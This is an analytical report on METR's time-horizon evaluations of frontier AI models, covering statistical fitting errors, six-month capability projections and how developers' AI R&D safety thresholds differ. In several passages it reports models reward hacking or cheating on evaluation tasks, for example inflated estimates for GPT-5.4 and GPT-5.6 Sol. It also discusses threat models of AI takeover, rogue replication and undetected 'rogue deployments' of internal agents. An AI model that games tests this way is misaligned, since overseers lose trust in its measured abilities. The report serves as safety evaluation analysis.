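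ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans when estimating the models' time horizons, and found that the intervals widened by only 14%. The increase was small because random errors across many tasks partly cancel. A consistent error would not cancel, and one as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The work is a forum post, and ErnestScribbler says AI wrote practically all the code, so the exact figures need checking.

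METR refitted Opus 4.6's results in eleven other ways. Some used curves that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks, and others assumed no particular formula. Estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and about 2 for the 80% horizon. For recent models, these methods lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%.

METR then tested which method predicts best by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest and comparing its predictions with the model's results on the missing family. A logistic curve with a single slope shared by all models predicted best, whereas METR's standard method fits a separate slope to each model. METR's figures imply that using the shared slope would give Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours, about a third less than the published 12 hours.

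**Mistakes in the analysis.** The penalty term in METR's fitting code, which METR corrected on March 3, 2026, also lay outside the intervals. Instead of maximizing only the log-likelihood, which measures how well the curve matches the results, the code maximized

C × (log-likelihood) − β²,

with C set to 10. Subtracting β² favors flatter curves, which tend to lengthen a strong model's 50% horizon and shorten a weak one's. METR raised C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible and accounts for the drop of up to 20% in recent models' horizons.

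Every redraw in the bootstrap used the same faulty code, so the error wasn't visible in the intervals. Most of the corrected values still fall well inside them. A full 20% reduction would lower the January estimate for Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 256, which is still above the interval's lower end of 170. The error also overstated the newest models' capabilities, which is safer than understating them for anyone relying on METR to rule out a danger.

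Faulty tasks lower a model's measured time horizon, since a model can't pass a task that doesn't work. Removing the seven that METR found while evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lengthened that model's horizon and GPT-5's by about 28% each, so the faults barely affected the comparison between the two. METR had looked for faults only in failed runs, which biases the adjustment upward because it would miss tasks whose faults made them too easy to pass.

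A model's measured time horizon also depends on how much of its ability the testers draw out. METR let GPT-5.1-Codex-Max process up to 32 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) on each attempt, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It therefore had little reason to think a larger token budget would have changed the result, but it could not rule out that someone would build a better scaffold (the software that runs the model and gives it tools).

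### The end of the suite

METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, in March 2026. According to the website Tokenfeed, METR put the model's horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval includes values below 16 hours, which seems to contradict "at least". The phrase probably expresses METR's judgment about its task suite. METR posted its warning about measurements above 16 hours when it added the model to its chart in May.

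Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, and none exceeds 30 hours. The 55-hour upper end is therefore well beyond any task METR gave the model. Tokenfeed describes it as a limit on what the test can measure, not on what the model can do. That description still overstates the test's range, because the measurement becomes unreliable long before 55 hours.

METR had tried to find this limit in November 2025, while evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the old suite. It constructed a hypothetical "composite" agent that matched the best real agent's performance on each task. The composite's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the doubtful tasks. Choosing the best agent for each task after seeing the results favors lucky runs, and some of those runs may have involved cheating, so METR did not think anyone could build an agent that did as well with only one attempt per task. The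 exercise showed that the suite could measure a horizon at least that long. The first interval for Opus 4.5 had an upper end of 20 hours, about twice the composite's horizon on the full suite.

Near the limit of what the suite can measure, a few tasks can determine the result. METR recalculated models' 50% horizons without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. Most horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed its high scores on the five RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of those tasks, which Opus 4.5 had never completed.

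That pattern would fit a model that had trained on the published tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. METR thought the scores were probably legitimate, since Opus 4.6 is unusually good at optimization problems in general. If so, 12 hours is a fair result on this suite, but a suite with fewer optimization problems would have given a much shorter time.

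By February 2026 METR considered even the enlarged suite nearly saturated, and in November it released an update with much longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The update includes more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. Longer tasks of the old kind could narrow the intervals, but they would not have revealed this weakness in designing evaluations.

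### Critics and METR's replies

The simplest criticism is that METR has too few tasks, and METR largely accepts it. Replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of the METR paper's authors explained that the team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars, because writing tasks and paying people to attempt them was very expensive. The aim was to measure a trend over several years, for which it hardly matters whether GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a horizon of half a second or three seconds. This is a good defense of the trend, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular model is dangerous. According to the creator's note for METR, the size of the dataset "is now becoming a problem".

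A more technical objection is that the curve has the wrong shape. METR assumes each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 AIs on the 228 tasks, using a spline (a flexible curve made of joined segments) to convert human time into difficulty for an AI. In his fit, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

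METR's creator had already written that some kind of spline would be better, but argued for keeping the simple curve because it is easier to understand, there are too few tasks to fit many more parameters, and reproducing the results already takes some 300,000 fits. Fithian reports that his estimates predict unseen results better. Flexible curves had no such advantage in METR's own test, but METR had fitted them to one model at a time. Both findings may be right if the gain comes from pooling many models' results, which METR's shared slope also does.

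Fithian's result makes it risky to treat a doubling as a constant unit of progress. The risk is smaller for the newest models, whose intervals lie above the flat region. Opus 4.5's interval began at 1 hour 49 minutes, so this objection does not rule out converting its width into months.

Other critics think METR understates what models can do. Programmers mostly use models in commercial coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and some argue that METR's own scaffolds must be worse. METR has replied that it tested both tools and found no significant advantage over its scaffolds. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did considerably worse in Codex than in METR's scaffold. METR suspected that Codex suits a different way of working from the one METR's tasks require, so the result doesn't settle how useful Codex is to a programmer who keeps intervening.

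METR takes task lengths only from successful human attempts, and just 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the data of Kwa and colleagues succeeded. Failed attempts also carry information. If someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. When ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28–47%. In the note for METR, the creator agrees that including failures would raise the estimated task lengths, but defends leaving them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. That would justify excluding only those failures, and without knowing how many there were, it is hard to say how much of the increase is real.

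### The figure people quote and the figure a rule-out needs

METR doesn't always lead with the same kind of figure. Its summary for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max began with the range, "between 75m and 350m", and put the point estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes in brackets. For Opus 4.5, it gave the estimate first, then the interval, then its reasons for doubting the upper end. For Mythos Preview, it gave a minimum.

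According to gentic.news, Anthropic's Alex Albert used a ratio to describe the same model, writing that an early version had a time horizon "more than 2x the next best model" at an 80% success rate. He didn't give the horizon in hours or a margin of error. A ratio is safer to quote in one respect, because errors that the models share largely cancel. But 80% horizons are especially sensitive to the choice of curve, as the twofold range for Opus 4.6 shows. A ratio also doesn't show whether either model is below a dangerous level.

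The website wrongly described the horizon as the time an agent can work unattended. Tokenfeed printed the minimum and the full interval, which is more useful than any single number.

The point estimate is the natural choice for describing a model or plotting a trend. Arguing that a model has reached some level requires the lower end of the interval to be above that level, while ruling out a level of concern requires the upper end to be below it. A developer that relied on the point estimate to rule out a level of concern could clear a model with a substantial chance of being above that level.

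The HCAST contributor is also sympathetic to the view that people who call a system safe need airtight proof, while their opponents need only establish reasonable doubt. METR followed a similar principle with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, using the 97.5th percentile of its bootstrap results to project how capable OpenAI's models might become.

For Opus 4.5, the verdict could depend on whether evaluators use the point estimate or the upper end of the margin of error. Suppose the level of concern were a horizon of 20 hours. The point estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes was well below that level, but the upper end of 20 hours 25 minutes was above it. After the re-measurement, the upper end was about 12 hours, which is also below the level. For an evaluator using the upper end, the extra long tasks would have changed the verdict even though the model was the same. Evaluators who want to rule out that a model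 has reached a level of concern therefore have a strong reason to pay for long tasks, even if those tasks hardly change the point estimate.

The upper end is still not a worst case, because the bootstrap ignores many other errors. Ignoring some of these is cautious, because several, such as noise in human times, probably make recent horizons too long, but others make horizons too short. If failed human attempts justified the largest increase ErnestScribbler found, Opus 4.5's upper end would rise from 12 hours to nearly 18. Evaluators making a careful rule-out would allow for such an increase or test the errors one by one, as METR did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by removing faulty tasks and trying other scaffolds.

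METR's tests support a claim that Mythos Preview is highly capable, but a developer that wants to rule out a dangerous level of autonomy needs other evidence, whichever figure it uses. The upper end of the estimate, 55 hours, comes from a part of the curve where METR has no tasks, so it would be a poor basis for concluding that the model is either safe or dangerous.

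## Judging the present model or projecting the trend

A time horizon describes one model at the time of testing, but developers keep training new ones. A reader can ask whether this model is dangerous, or whether the models built over the next few months could be. A short horizon may be enough to answer the first question but not the second. A developer and an outside evaluator who agree about the tested model can therefore still publish different verdicts, if one is judging that model and the other is judging future ones.

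### What each verdict covers

OpenAI's verdicts on AI R&D automation apply to the model it is releasing. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) bases its rule-out for AI self-improvement on five sets of tests. One tests whether the model can reproduce code changes that OpenAI employees wrote, and another whether it can diagnose 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day.

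The card reports "modest improvement" on all the self-improvement tests, but not enough to meet the High thresholds. Three months earlier, OpenAI had used the same sentence in its system card for GPT-5. If both statements are right, the newer model was closer to the thresholds than the older one, but neither card estimates how far below them it remained, so someone reading the second card can't tell whether one more modest improvement would cross them.

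In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max card, OpenAI did look ahead on cybersecurity, where it expected its models to cross the High threshold "in the near future". Its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, recommended harder cybersecurity tests and faster investment in safeguards. OpenAI was evidently willing to forecast when it thought a threshold was near. The card's only forecast on AI self-improvement is METR's.

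A safety policy can also allow for future progress by requiring a developer to show that a model is neither at a threshold nor very close to it. How long this margin in ability lasts depends on how fast models improve. If "very close" meant within a factor of two of some threshold time horizon, a model with just under half that horizon would pass, and its successors would reach the threshold in about 89 days on METR's fastest trend or 196 days on its slowest.

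METR began to include future models in its conclusions with its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes that evaluation as a step forward in assessing the risk from "a new model, or near-future models". As OpenAI summarizes it, METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 and thought it unlikely that the model could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, replicate on its own, or strategically mislead researchers about its abilities. METR added that these conclusions held with some margin and would probably still hold after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5, but no larger.

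METR said it wanted the margin because a developer can use a model internally, and a thief can steal it, before anyone outside the company tests it. If METR had found a serious danger in GPT-5, the best time to add protections would already have passed. Even an accurate assessment comes too late for those risks if it covers only the finished model.

The margin was fairly small. METR had measured o3's horizon at 1 hour 30 minutes and GPT-5's at about 2 hours 15 minutes, so another gain of the same proportion would raise the horizon to about 3 hours 20 minutes. METR had added the two models to its public chart 112 days apart, which suggests that OpenAI could use up the margin in about four months.

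GPT-5.2 came out four months later, in December 2025, and METR estimated its time horizon at a little under six hours. METR made this estimate on its new task suite, so it can't be compared directly with the margin as first calculated. On the new suite, o3's horizon was 121 minutes and GPT-5's was 214, and another improvement of the same proportion would give about 6 hours 20 minutes. That puts GPT-5.2 near the edge of the margin, but METR later corrected its fitting code, which makes it hard to say on which side.

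METR also came to see this kind of margin as circular. A statement that covers only small improvements can't be proved wrong by a large one, so it doesn't indicate how soon a large one will come. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR wrote that a forecast should be defined by inputs such as calendar time or added computing power. Its next forecast covered a fixed period of six months.

### The projection of November 2025

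METR wanted an upper bound on the horizon that OpenAI's models could reach by April 2026 if past trends continued. Its calculation had three steps:

1. METR redrew its data at random many times, as it does for a confidence interval. From each redraw it estimated both the current horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, h, and the doubling time of OpenAI's models over the past years, d.
2. It projected each redraw forward, but started the clock 60 days before the model's release. OpenAI might have had a model that good in internal use for some time before releasing it.
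3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of all the projections.

For a date T days after the release, one redraw gives

projected horizon = h × 2^((T + 60)/d).

METR estimated h and d together because their errors are linked. A redraw that lengthens the newest model's horizon also raises the apparent rate of progress from the older models. Drawing h and d separately would break this link and could make the upper bound too low.

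The result was 13 hours 25 minutes. To reach that figure from METR's central estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, the horizon would have to double 2.3 times. The 60 days and the months to April add up to roughly 200 days, so it would have to double about every 87 days. If the true horizon was instead at the top of the interval, 5 hours 50 minutes, doubling every 166 days would be enough.

Starting from the central estimate, a doubling time of 196 days gives about 5.5 hours by April, and a doubling time of four months gives about 8.4 hours. METR called its projection aggressive, and it was aggressive compared with these figures. But two months later METR refitted the trend to all developers' models since 2024 and got a doubling time of 89 days. The central estimate would have needed to grow at about that pace to reach 13 hours 25 minutes.

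METR then rounded up to a ceiling of 20 hours. It believed that most projection methods would give an upper bound below that. It had chosen the 60-day shift before OpenAI told it anything on the subject. OpenAI later shared confidential information that, according to METR, supported the ceiling, but outsiders can't check this part of the argument.

The step from 13 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours allows for another 0.58 doublings, which is less than two months of progress at 89 days per doubling and nearly four months at 196 days.

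METR thought a 20-hour horizon was too short for AI to speed up researchers tenfold, which it argued would require AI to do nearly all the engineering with minimal oversight. A model with that horizon would fail at least half the time on longer tasks, such as writing a text-based adventure game to a specification. METR expected the tasks the model could complete 80% of the time to be about a quarter as long, so the model would fail more than one time in five on day-long tasks. In at least some areas, checking and correcting a program in detail takes more than a tenth as long as writing it, so researchers who had to check everything would work less than ten times faster even if the AI wrote the program instantly.

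METR thought rogue replication would be harder still, because an agent would have to keep working while the police or fraud investigators tried to stop it. It pointed out that agents that solved hour-long programming tasks had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organizing a party.

These arguments are reasonable, but nobody had tested a 20-hour model in real work when METR made them. METR's experience came from models with horizons of at most a few hours. METR projected the horizon with an explicit formula but assumed that the gap between test scores and practical ability would stay wide. If developers found a way to make agents much more reliable, that assumption could fail even if the horizon followed its trend exactly.

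METR's verdict on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was more reassuring than OpenAI's. OpenAI concluded that the model was below a threshold, while METR concluded that any on-trend agent OpenAI developed in the next six months would pose a very low risk of an AI takeover.

### How the projection held up

Under METR's standard scoring, OpenAI's public models stayed far below the bound. METR estimated just under six hours for both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which was released in February 2026. The second-hand figure for GPT-5.4, which METR added to its chart on April 10, is about 5.7 hours. All three estimates are close to the 5.5 hours that the slow trend implied for April, although OpenAI's models reached that level in December and then stopped improving on this measure. Part of the December rise probably came from the change of task suite, which raised METR's estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

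This check is incomplete, however, because the public chart leaves out models in internal use, which METR's projection covered. GPT-5.5 was public by May but had no published estimate, and METR warns against treating the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. The scoring rule also affects the comparison, since counting reward hacks as successes raises the second-hand figure for GPT-5.4 to about 13 hours, just under the bound.

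GPT-5.6 Sol came in June, after the six months had ended. Its standard estimate of 11.3 hours was still below what METR had thought possible for April, but the estimates under the other two scoring rules were far above 20 hours.

Anthropic's models did much better on the test than OpenAI's. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR put Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours after testing it in March. Mythos Preview's point estimate had therefore passed 13 hours 25 minutes before April, though the lower end of its interval had not. METR had fitted its projection to OpenAI's models and stated its conclusion only for OpenAI, so these results don't refute it. But a report on one company's model can't rule out dangerous models from other companies, and anyone who took the projection as a forecast for the whole industry would have been misled.

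METR's tests are unreliable above 16 hours, so they can't establish whether Mythos Preview also passed 20. METR had set its ceiling slightly above what even its enlarged suite could measure.

METR doesn't seem to have kept the 20-hour ceiling. Its statement on Sol includes no six-month projection and doesn't compare any estimate with 20 hours. The November method would have been little help, because even the lowest of Sol's three estimates has an interval that extends to 40 hours. A reader who required the upper end of the interval to be below 20 hours could not have cleared Sol itself, let alone its successors.

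The executive summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) doesn't mention a horizon ceiling either. METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust. It forecast that their plausible robustness would "increase substantially in the coming months", but gave no number.

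METR's November assessment had left out general sabotage by AI inside laboratories, and a small rogue deployment may need less ability than either of the two harms it had covered. METR could therefore have dropped the ceiling without deciding that 20 hours was dangerous. But it published no new horizon at which it would start to worry, and the old one was no longer very useful.

### One series of measurements, several trends

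A projection needs a growth rate, and METR's data supply several. When METR introduced its new task suite in January 2026, it published doubling times for three starting dates and two versions of the suite, with 95% intervals for some of them:

| Models released | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
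| since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(METR didn't retest the oldest models, so the new-suite figure since 2019 uses their old-suite estimates.)

These differences become large as they compound. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. After six months, the horizon on the faster trend is only about 2.2 times as long as on the slower one, which is a good reason to keep projections short.

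Progress may really have sped up around 2024, but the choice of tasks also affects the trend. On the new suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimates for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones makes the trend line steeper. Between the first version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, released about 32 months apart, the doubling time is 172 days on the old suite and 151 days on the new one.

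METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends. It considers the new suite better overall. The most alarming of the three new-suite figures, 89 days, is also the least certain, because the fit since 2024 uses the fewest models and METR gives no interval for it.

Most other estimates of the doubling time are close to METR's figure for the period since 2023. Poleg, a writer who charts METR's results on his personal site, lists about 188 days over all years and 129 days since 2023. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months, or about 128 days. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures, gave 4 to 4.5 months, and Anthropic's *When AI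 builds itself* (2026) gave roughly four months. A developer and a government institute thus read the recent trend almost identically, but all these estimates draw on METR's measurements, so they don't independently confirm one another.

For projections, the 80% horizon has the advantage of being shorter than the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6's was only a little over an hour, and METR has many more tasks of that length than of 16 hours. If the slope of the success curve stays the same from model to model, the two horizons double at the same rate, so evaluators could track progress with the 80% horizon for longer. But the 80% horizon depends more on which curve METR fits.

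One new model's result rarely shows which trend is right. The result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell between the predictions of a seven-month and a four-month doubling time, and METR found it consistent with both. The LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the chart shows a trend over several years but is too noisy over shorter periods. It points to GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months apart, whose intervals overlap substantially although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously more capable. Overlapping intervals exaggerate the noise, but the post is right that the data can't show whether Opus 4.6 was on the trend or a year ahead of it.

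That uncertainty affects the starting point of a projection as well as its growth rate. The published horizon for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, while METR's shared-slope fit implies about eight. Six months of growth from each starting point gives:

| Doubling time | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 50 h | 33 h |
| four months | 34 h | 23 h |
| 196 days | 23 h | 15 h |

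Five of the six results are above 20 hours. Only the result for the slowest trend from the lower starting point is below METR's old ceiling and within the range that METR's suite can measure reliably. All six are central projections, without the 60-day shift or the 97.5th percentile that METR used in November. METR's upper bound for OpenAI's models that month was comfortably below 20 hours, but a similar calculation for Anthropic's best public model three months later would have exceeded 20 hours.

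METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), written by one of the method's creators, warns that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. A six-month projection given to the nearest hour would overstate that precision. The table is better read as placing the answer anywhere from two days to more than a week of human work.

### Using the trend to judge Sol

In November METR had used a measurement and a trend to predict future models, but for Sol it used the trend to help make up for a measurement that had failed. Although METR trusted none of its three estimates for Sol, it concluded that the model's abilities in software and research tasks were "not significantly beyond the state-of-the-art", and so that it would not enable fully automated AI R&D. METR based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

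The trend provides some information. METR published its evaluation of Sol about 140 days after Opus 4.6 was released. The slowest and fastest trends give 20 and 36 hours for Sol when projected from Opus 4.6's 12 hours. They give about 6 and 15 hours when projected from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's own model from the previous November. The standard estimate for Sol, 11.3 hours, is within the second range.

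The other estimates fit the trend less well. A real horizon of 71 hours would mean that the best models' horizon had doubled every 55 days since Opus 4.6, and 270 hours would mean every 31 days. METR has never measured sustained growth that fast, so it is reasonable to suspect that most of the 270 hours came from cheating rather than engineering skill.

But the estimate from the trend depends only on Sol's release date, so it would have been the same for any model released that month, including one that had broken the trend. Evaluators test each new model partly to find out whether it has broken the trend, and relying on the trend when the test fails assumes that it hasn't.

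Suppose, for illustration, that one new model in 20 is far above the trend. If a test fails equally often for ordinary and exceptional models, a failed test leaves the probability that the model is exceptional at 5%. If tests fail twice as often for exceptional models, perhaps because they run out of hard tasks or find more ways to cheat, the probability rises to about 10%. So the trend can justify thinking that Sol was probably ordinary, but it can't lower the risk below what it was before anyone tested the model.

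The benchmark scores are better evidence because they come from Sol itself. But they also came from OpenAI, so the outside evaluator based its conclusion partly on the developer's measurements where its own had failed.

Another weakness of the comparison with the state of the art is that it reassures only if the best existing models are known to be well short of automating research. Mythos Preview was already at or beyond the limit of METR's suite, so the finding that Sol was not much better than the leading models doesn't establish an upper limit on what Sol could do. METR had other reasons to think those models were limited, including the evidence on internal agents in its *Frontier Risk Report*. But that report dealt mainly with rogue deployments, and its assessment period had ended in mid-March.

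METR's conclusion about Sol may well be right, but it is a judgment from background knowledge. It deserves less confidence than the rule-out for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, where METR had a usable measurement and tested it in several ways.

### The case for and against projecting

The main objection to projecting is that trends can break. METR made its November forecast assuming no major algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power. The forecast's 97.5th percentile accounts for uncertainty about past data but not for such events, so OpenAI may have had more than a 2.5% chance of exceeding it. METR also admitted that it had been making projections for only about eight months, too short a time to learn how reliable they were.

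Trends can also slow down. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers could increase the computing power used for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, much faster than their total spending while it was a small share of the total, but can't once the share is large. If this is right, a projection from the trend since 2024 will overshoot.

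METR's data can't show when growth might level off. METR found that exponential growth fits the models released up to March 2025 much better than linear growth or hyperbolic growth, which would reach infinity at a finite date. It rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of slowing. But it also notes that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. A good exponential fit is therefore weak evidence that growth won't level off soon.

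A second objection is that nobody can check a projection once the test is saturated. METR's 228 tasks could not distinguish a model with a 50-hour horizon from one with a 30-hour horizon.

The third objection is that a longer horizon may not mean much more useful work. METR's randomized trial, described in its 2025 progress report, found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, even though the best models already had horizons of about an hour. When METR ran an agent on a small set of the same tasks, its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. A projection of test scores could therefore put the date when AI speeds up research much too early.

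For a safety verdict, though, this third objection mostly supports projecting the trend. If tests overstate practical ability, an upper bound on test scores is a cautious upper bound on what models can do in a laboratory. METR used this argument in November. The argument holds only if the gap between test scores and practical ability doesn't close faster than the horizon grows, and developers have strong commercial reasons to close it.

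The best reply to all three objections is that a verdict on the present model also involves a forecast. People keep relying on the verdict while the developer trains the next model and uses that model internally. Unless someone tests the new model as soon as it exists, people who rely on the old verdict are in effect assuming that nothing important has changed. With doubling times between three and seven months, that assumption is less plausible than a rough projection with wide margins.

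Developers are in some ways better placed than METR to make such projections. They know how much computing power they plan to use, which new methods look promising and how good their unreleased models are. METR needed confidential information from OpenAI to feel sure of its 20-hour ceiling, and said it hoped to work with developers to assess future risks based on their actual plans. A developer could publish an estimate of when its models will reach a threshold, and METR or another evaluator could check the reasoning.

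The alternative is to look at internal models more often. METR designed the *Frontier Risk Report* as a recurring review of each company, independent of product releases, so that evaluators don't have to guess how far internal models are ahead of public ones. METR tentatively plans the next review for late 2026. If it takes place eight months after the first one ended, horizons will have grown about 2.4-fold on METR's slowest trend and nearly sevenfold on its fastest.

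## One result under differently worded thresholds

On June 26, 2026, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that Sol did not reach the High threshold, which is lower than Critical. If Sol had reached High but not Critical, METR would have been right and OpenAI wrong. The two conclusions are compatible, but METR's supports only the part of OpenAI's that was easier to establish, that Sol fell short of Critical.

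OpenAI's summary in the system card credits METR only with the judgment that Sol would not enable fully automated AI R&D. But the summary comes directly after the tests OpenAI based its own verdict on, so a reader who doesn't know how the two thresholds are defined could easily mistake it for a second opinion on whether Sol reaches High.

### The definitions

OpenAI defines its levels in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025. METR still cited that version when it judged Sol. Google DeepMind defines its levels for machine-learning research in version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025.

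Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had two thresholds for AI research, AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5. The company replaced both with a single threshold when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It reworded that threshold in April and again in July, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). METR sets no policy for developers, but it has its own test of when automated research becomes dangerous.

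| Threshold | What would have to be true | Compared with | Evidence that could show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High (April 2025) | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 | Trials of researchers with and without the model |
| OpenAI Critical (April 2025) | A superhuman AI research scientist exists, or a new generation of models takes a fifth of the usual time, for several months | The pace of development in 2024 | Tests on whole research projects, or the dates of successive models |
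| Anthropic AI R&D-4 (v2.2, May 2025) | AI can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | A kind of employee, with no baseline year | Long trials in a junior researcher's job |
| Anthropic AI R&D-5 (v2.2, May 2025) | Effective training compute grows as much in one year as it used to in two | The average for early 2018 to early 2024 | Estimates of computing power and algorithmic efficiency |
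| Anthropic v3.0 (February 2026) | A model could compress two years of AI progress into one | 2018–2024 | A measure of progress, and evidence of what the model contributed |
| Anthropic v3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research | The company's research staff, or both the expected pace and the fastest sustained pace without much help from AI | Replacement trials, or a capability index over several generations of models |
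| Google DeepMind acceleration level 1 (September 2025) | The use of AI has substantially sped up AI progress | Historical rates, with no fixed year | A measure of progress, and evidence of its cause |
| Google DeepMind automation level 1 (September 2025) | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | The human team | Replacement trials |
| METR (November 2025) | AI speeds up researchers more than tenfold, or otherwise sets off an explosion in AI progress | Researchers with no AI help | Trials of researchers, or proof that AI can do almost all the engineering |

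(Effective training compute combines the computing power used to train a model with the gains from better algorithms.)

The multiples in this table can't be compared directly, because METR's is a tenfold increase in how fast researchers work and Anthropic's is a doubling of how fast AI improves. Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress. One obvious reason is that research also needs computing power.

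A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose AI makes researchers s times as fast, nothing else changes, and progress speeds up by a factor of

s^a,

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much progress depends on researchers' work. If a is 0.5, doubling the rate of progress takes a fourfold speed-up of researchers, and the fivefold rate in OpenAI's Critical level takes a 25-fold one. If a is 0.3, the same two rates take speed-ups of about 10 and more than 200. METR's tenfold speed-up and Anthropic's doubling therefore amount to the same thing only if a is about 0.3. If progress depends more on researchers than that, a company would reach Anthropic's level first, and if it depends less on them, METR's.

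OpenAI's High level is much lower than the levels based on full automation or doubled progress. If giving every researcher an assistant counts as a twofold speed-up, progress would be only about 1.4 times as fast when a is 0.5, and 1.2 times as fast when a is 0.3. Saying a model is "below High" is therefore a stronger claim than saying it has reached none of those other levels.

Anthropic's doubling also depends on its baseline. AI progress compounds, so doubling its rate means squaring a year's growth. In version 3.4's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, which makes ninefold growth, so a year at double the rate brings 81-fold growth. Version 2.2 used a much faster baseline of about 35-fold growth, which Anthropic calculated by multiplying yearly factors of 4.2 for computing power, 2.8 for algorithms and 3 for improvements made after training.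 Squaring 35 gives 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

The difference affects how much warning the threshold gives. The commentator thezvi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic now sees a doubling as a potential early warning and worries most about growth of between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold in a year. On the 2025 baseline, a doubling would already fall within that range, so the warning would hardly be early. A doubling gives early warning only if normal growth is much slower, as in the ninefold example.

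### Sol against each level

Anthropic and Google DeepMind apply their thresholds to their own models, so measuring Sol against those thresholds is a hypothetical exercise. It shows how much a verdict depends on how a threshold is worded.

| Threshold | What the evidence on Sol supports | Further assumption |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High | Open on the published evidence | A way to convert test scores into help for researchers |
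| OpenAI Critical | Not a superhuman research scientist | The tests drew out most of Sol's ability; the pace of development needs other data |
| Anthropic AI R&D-4 | Probably not reached | The tests resemble a junior researcher's whole job |
| Anthropic AI R&D-5, v3.0 and the doubling in v3.4 | No verdict | A rate of progress and, for v3.0 and v3.4, its cause |
| Anthropic v3.4, replacing all research staff | Not reached | The tests drew out most of Sol's ability |
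| Google DeepMind acceleration | No verdict | A rate of progress and its cause |
| Google DeepMind automation | Not reached, if "any team" means every team | The tests drew out most of Sol's ability |
| METR's tenfold speed-up | Probably not reached | A tenfold speed-up requires almost full automation |

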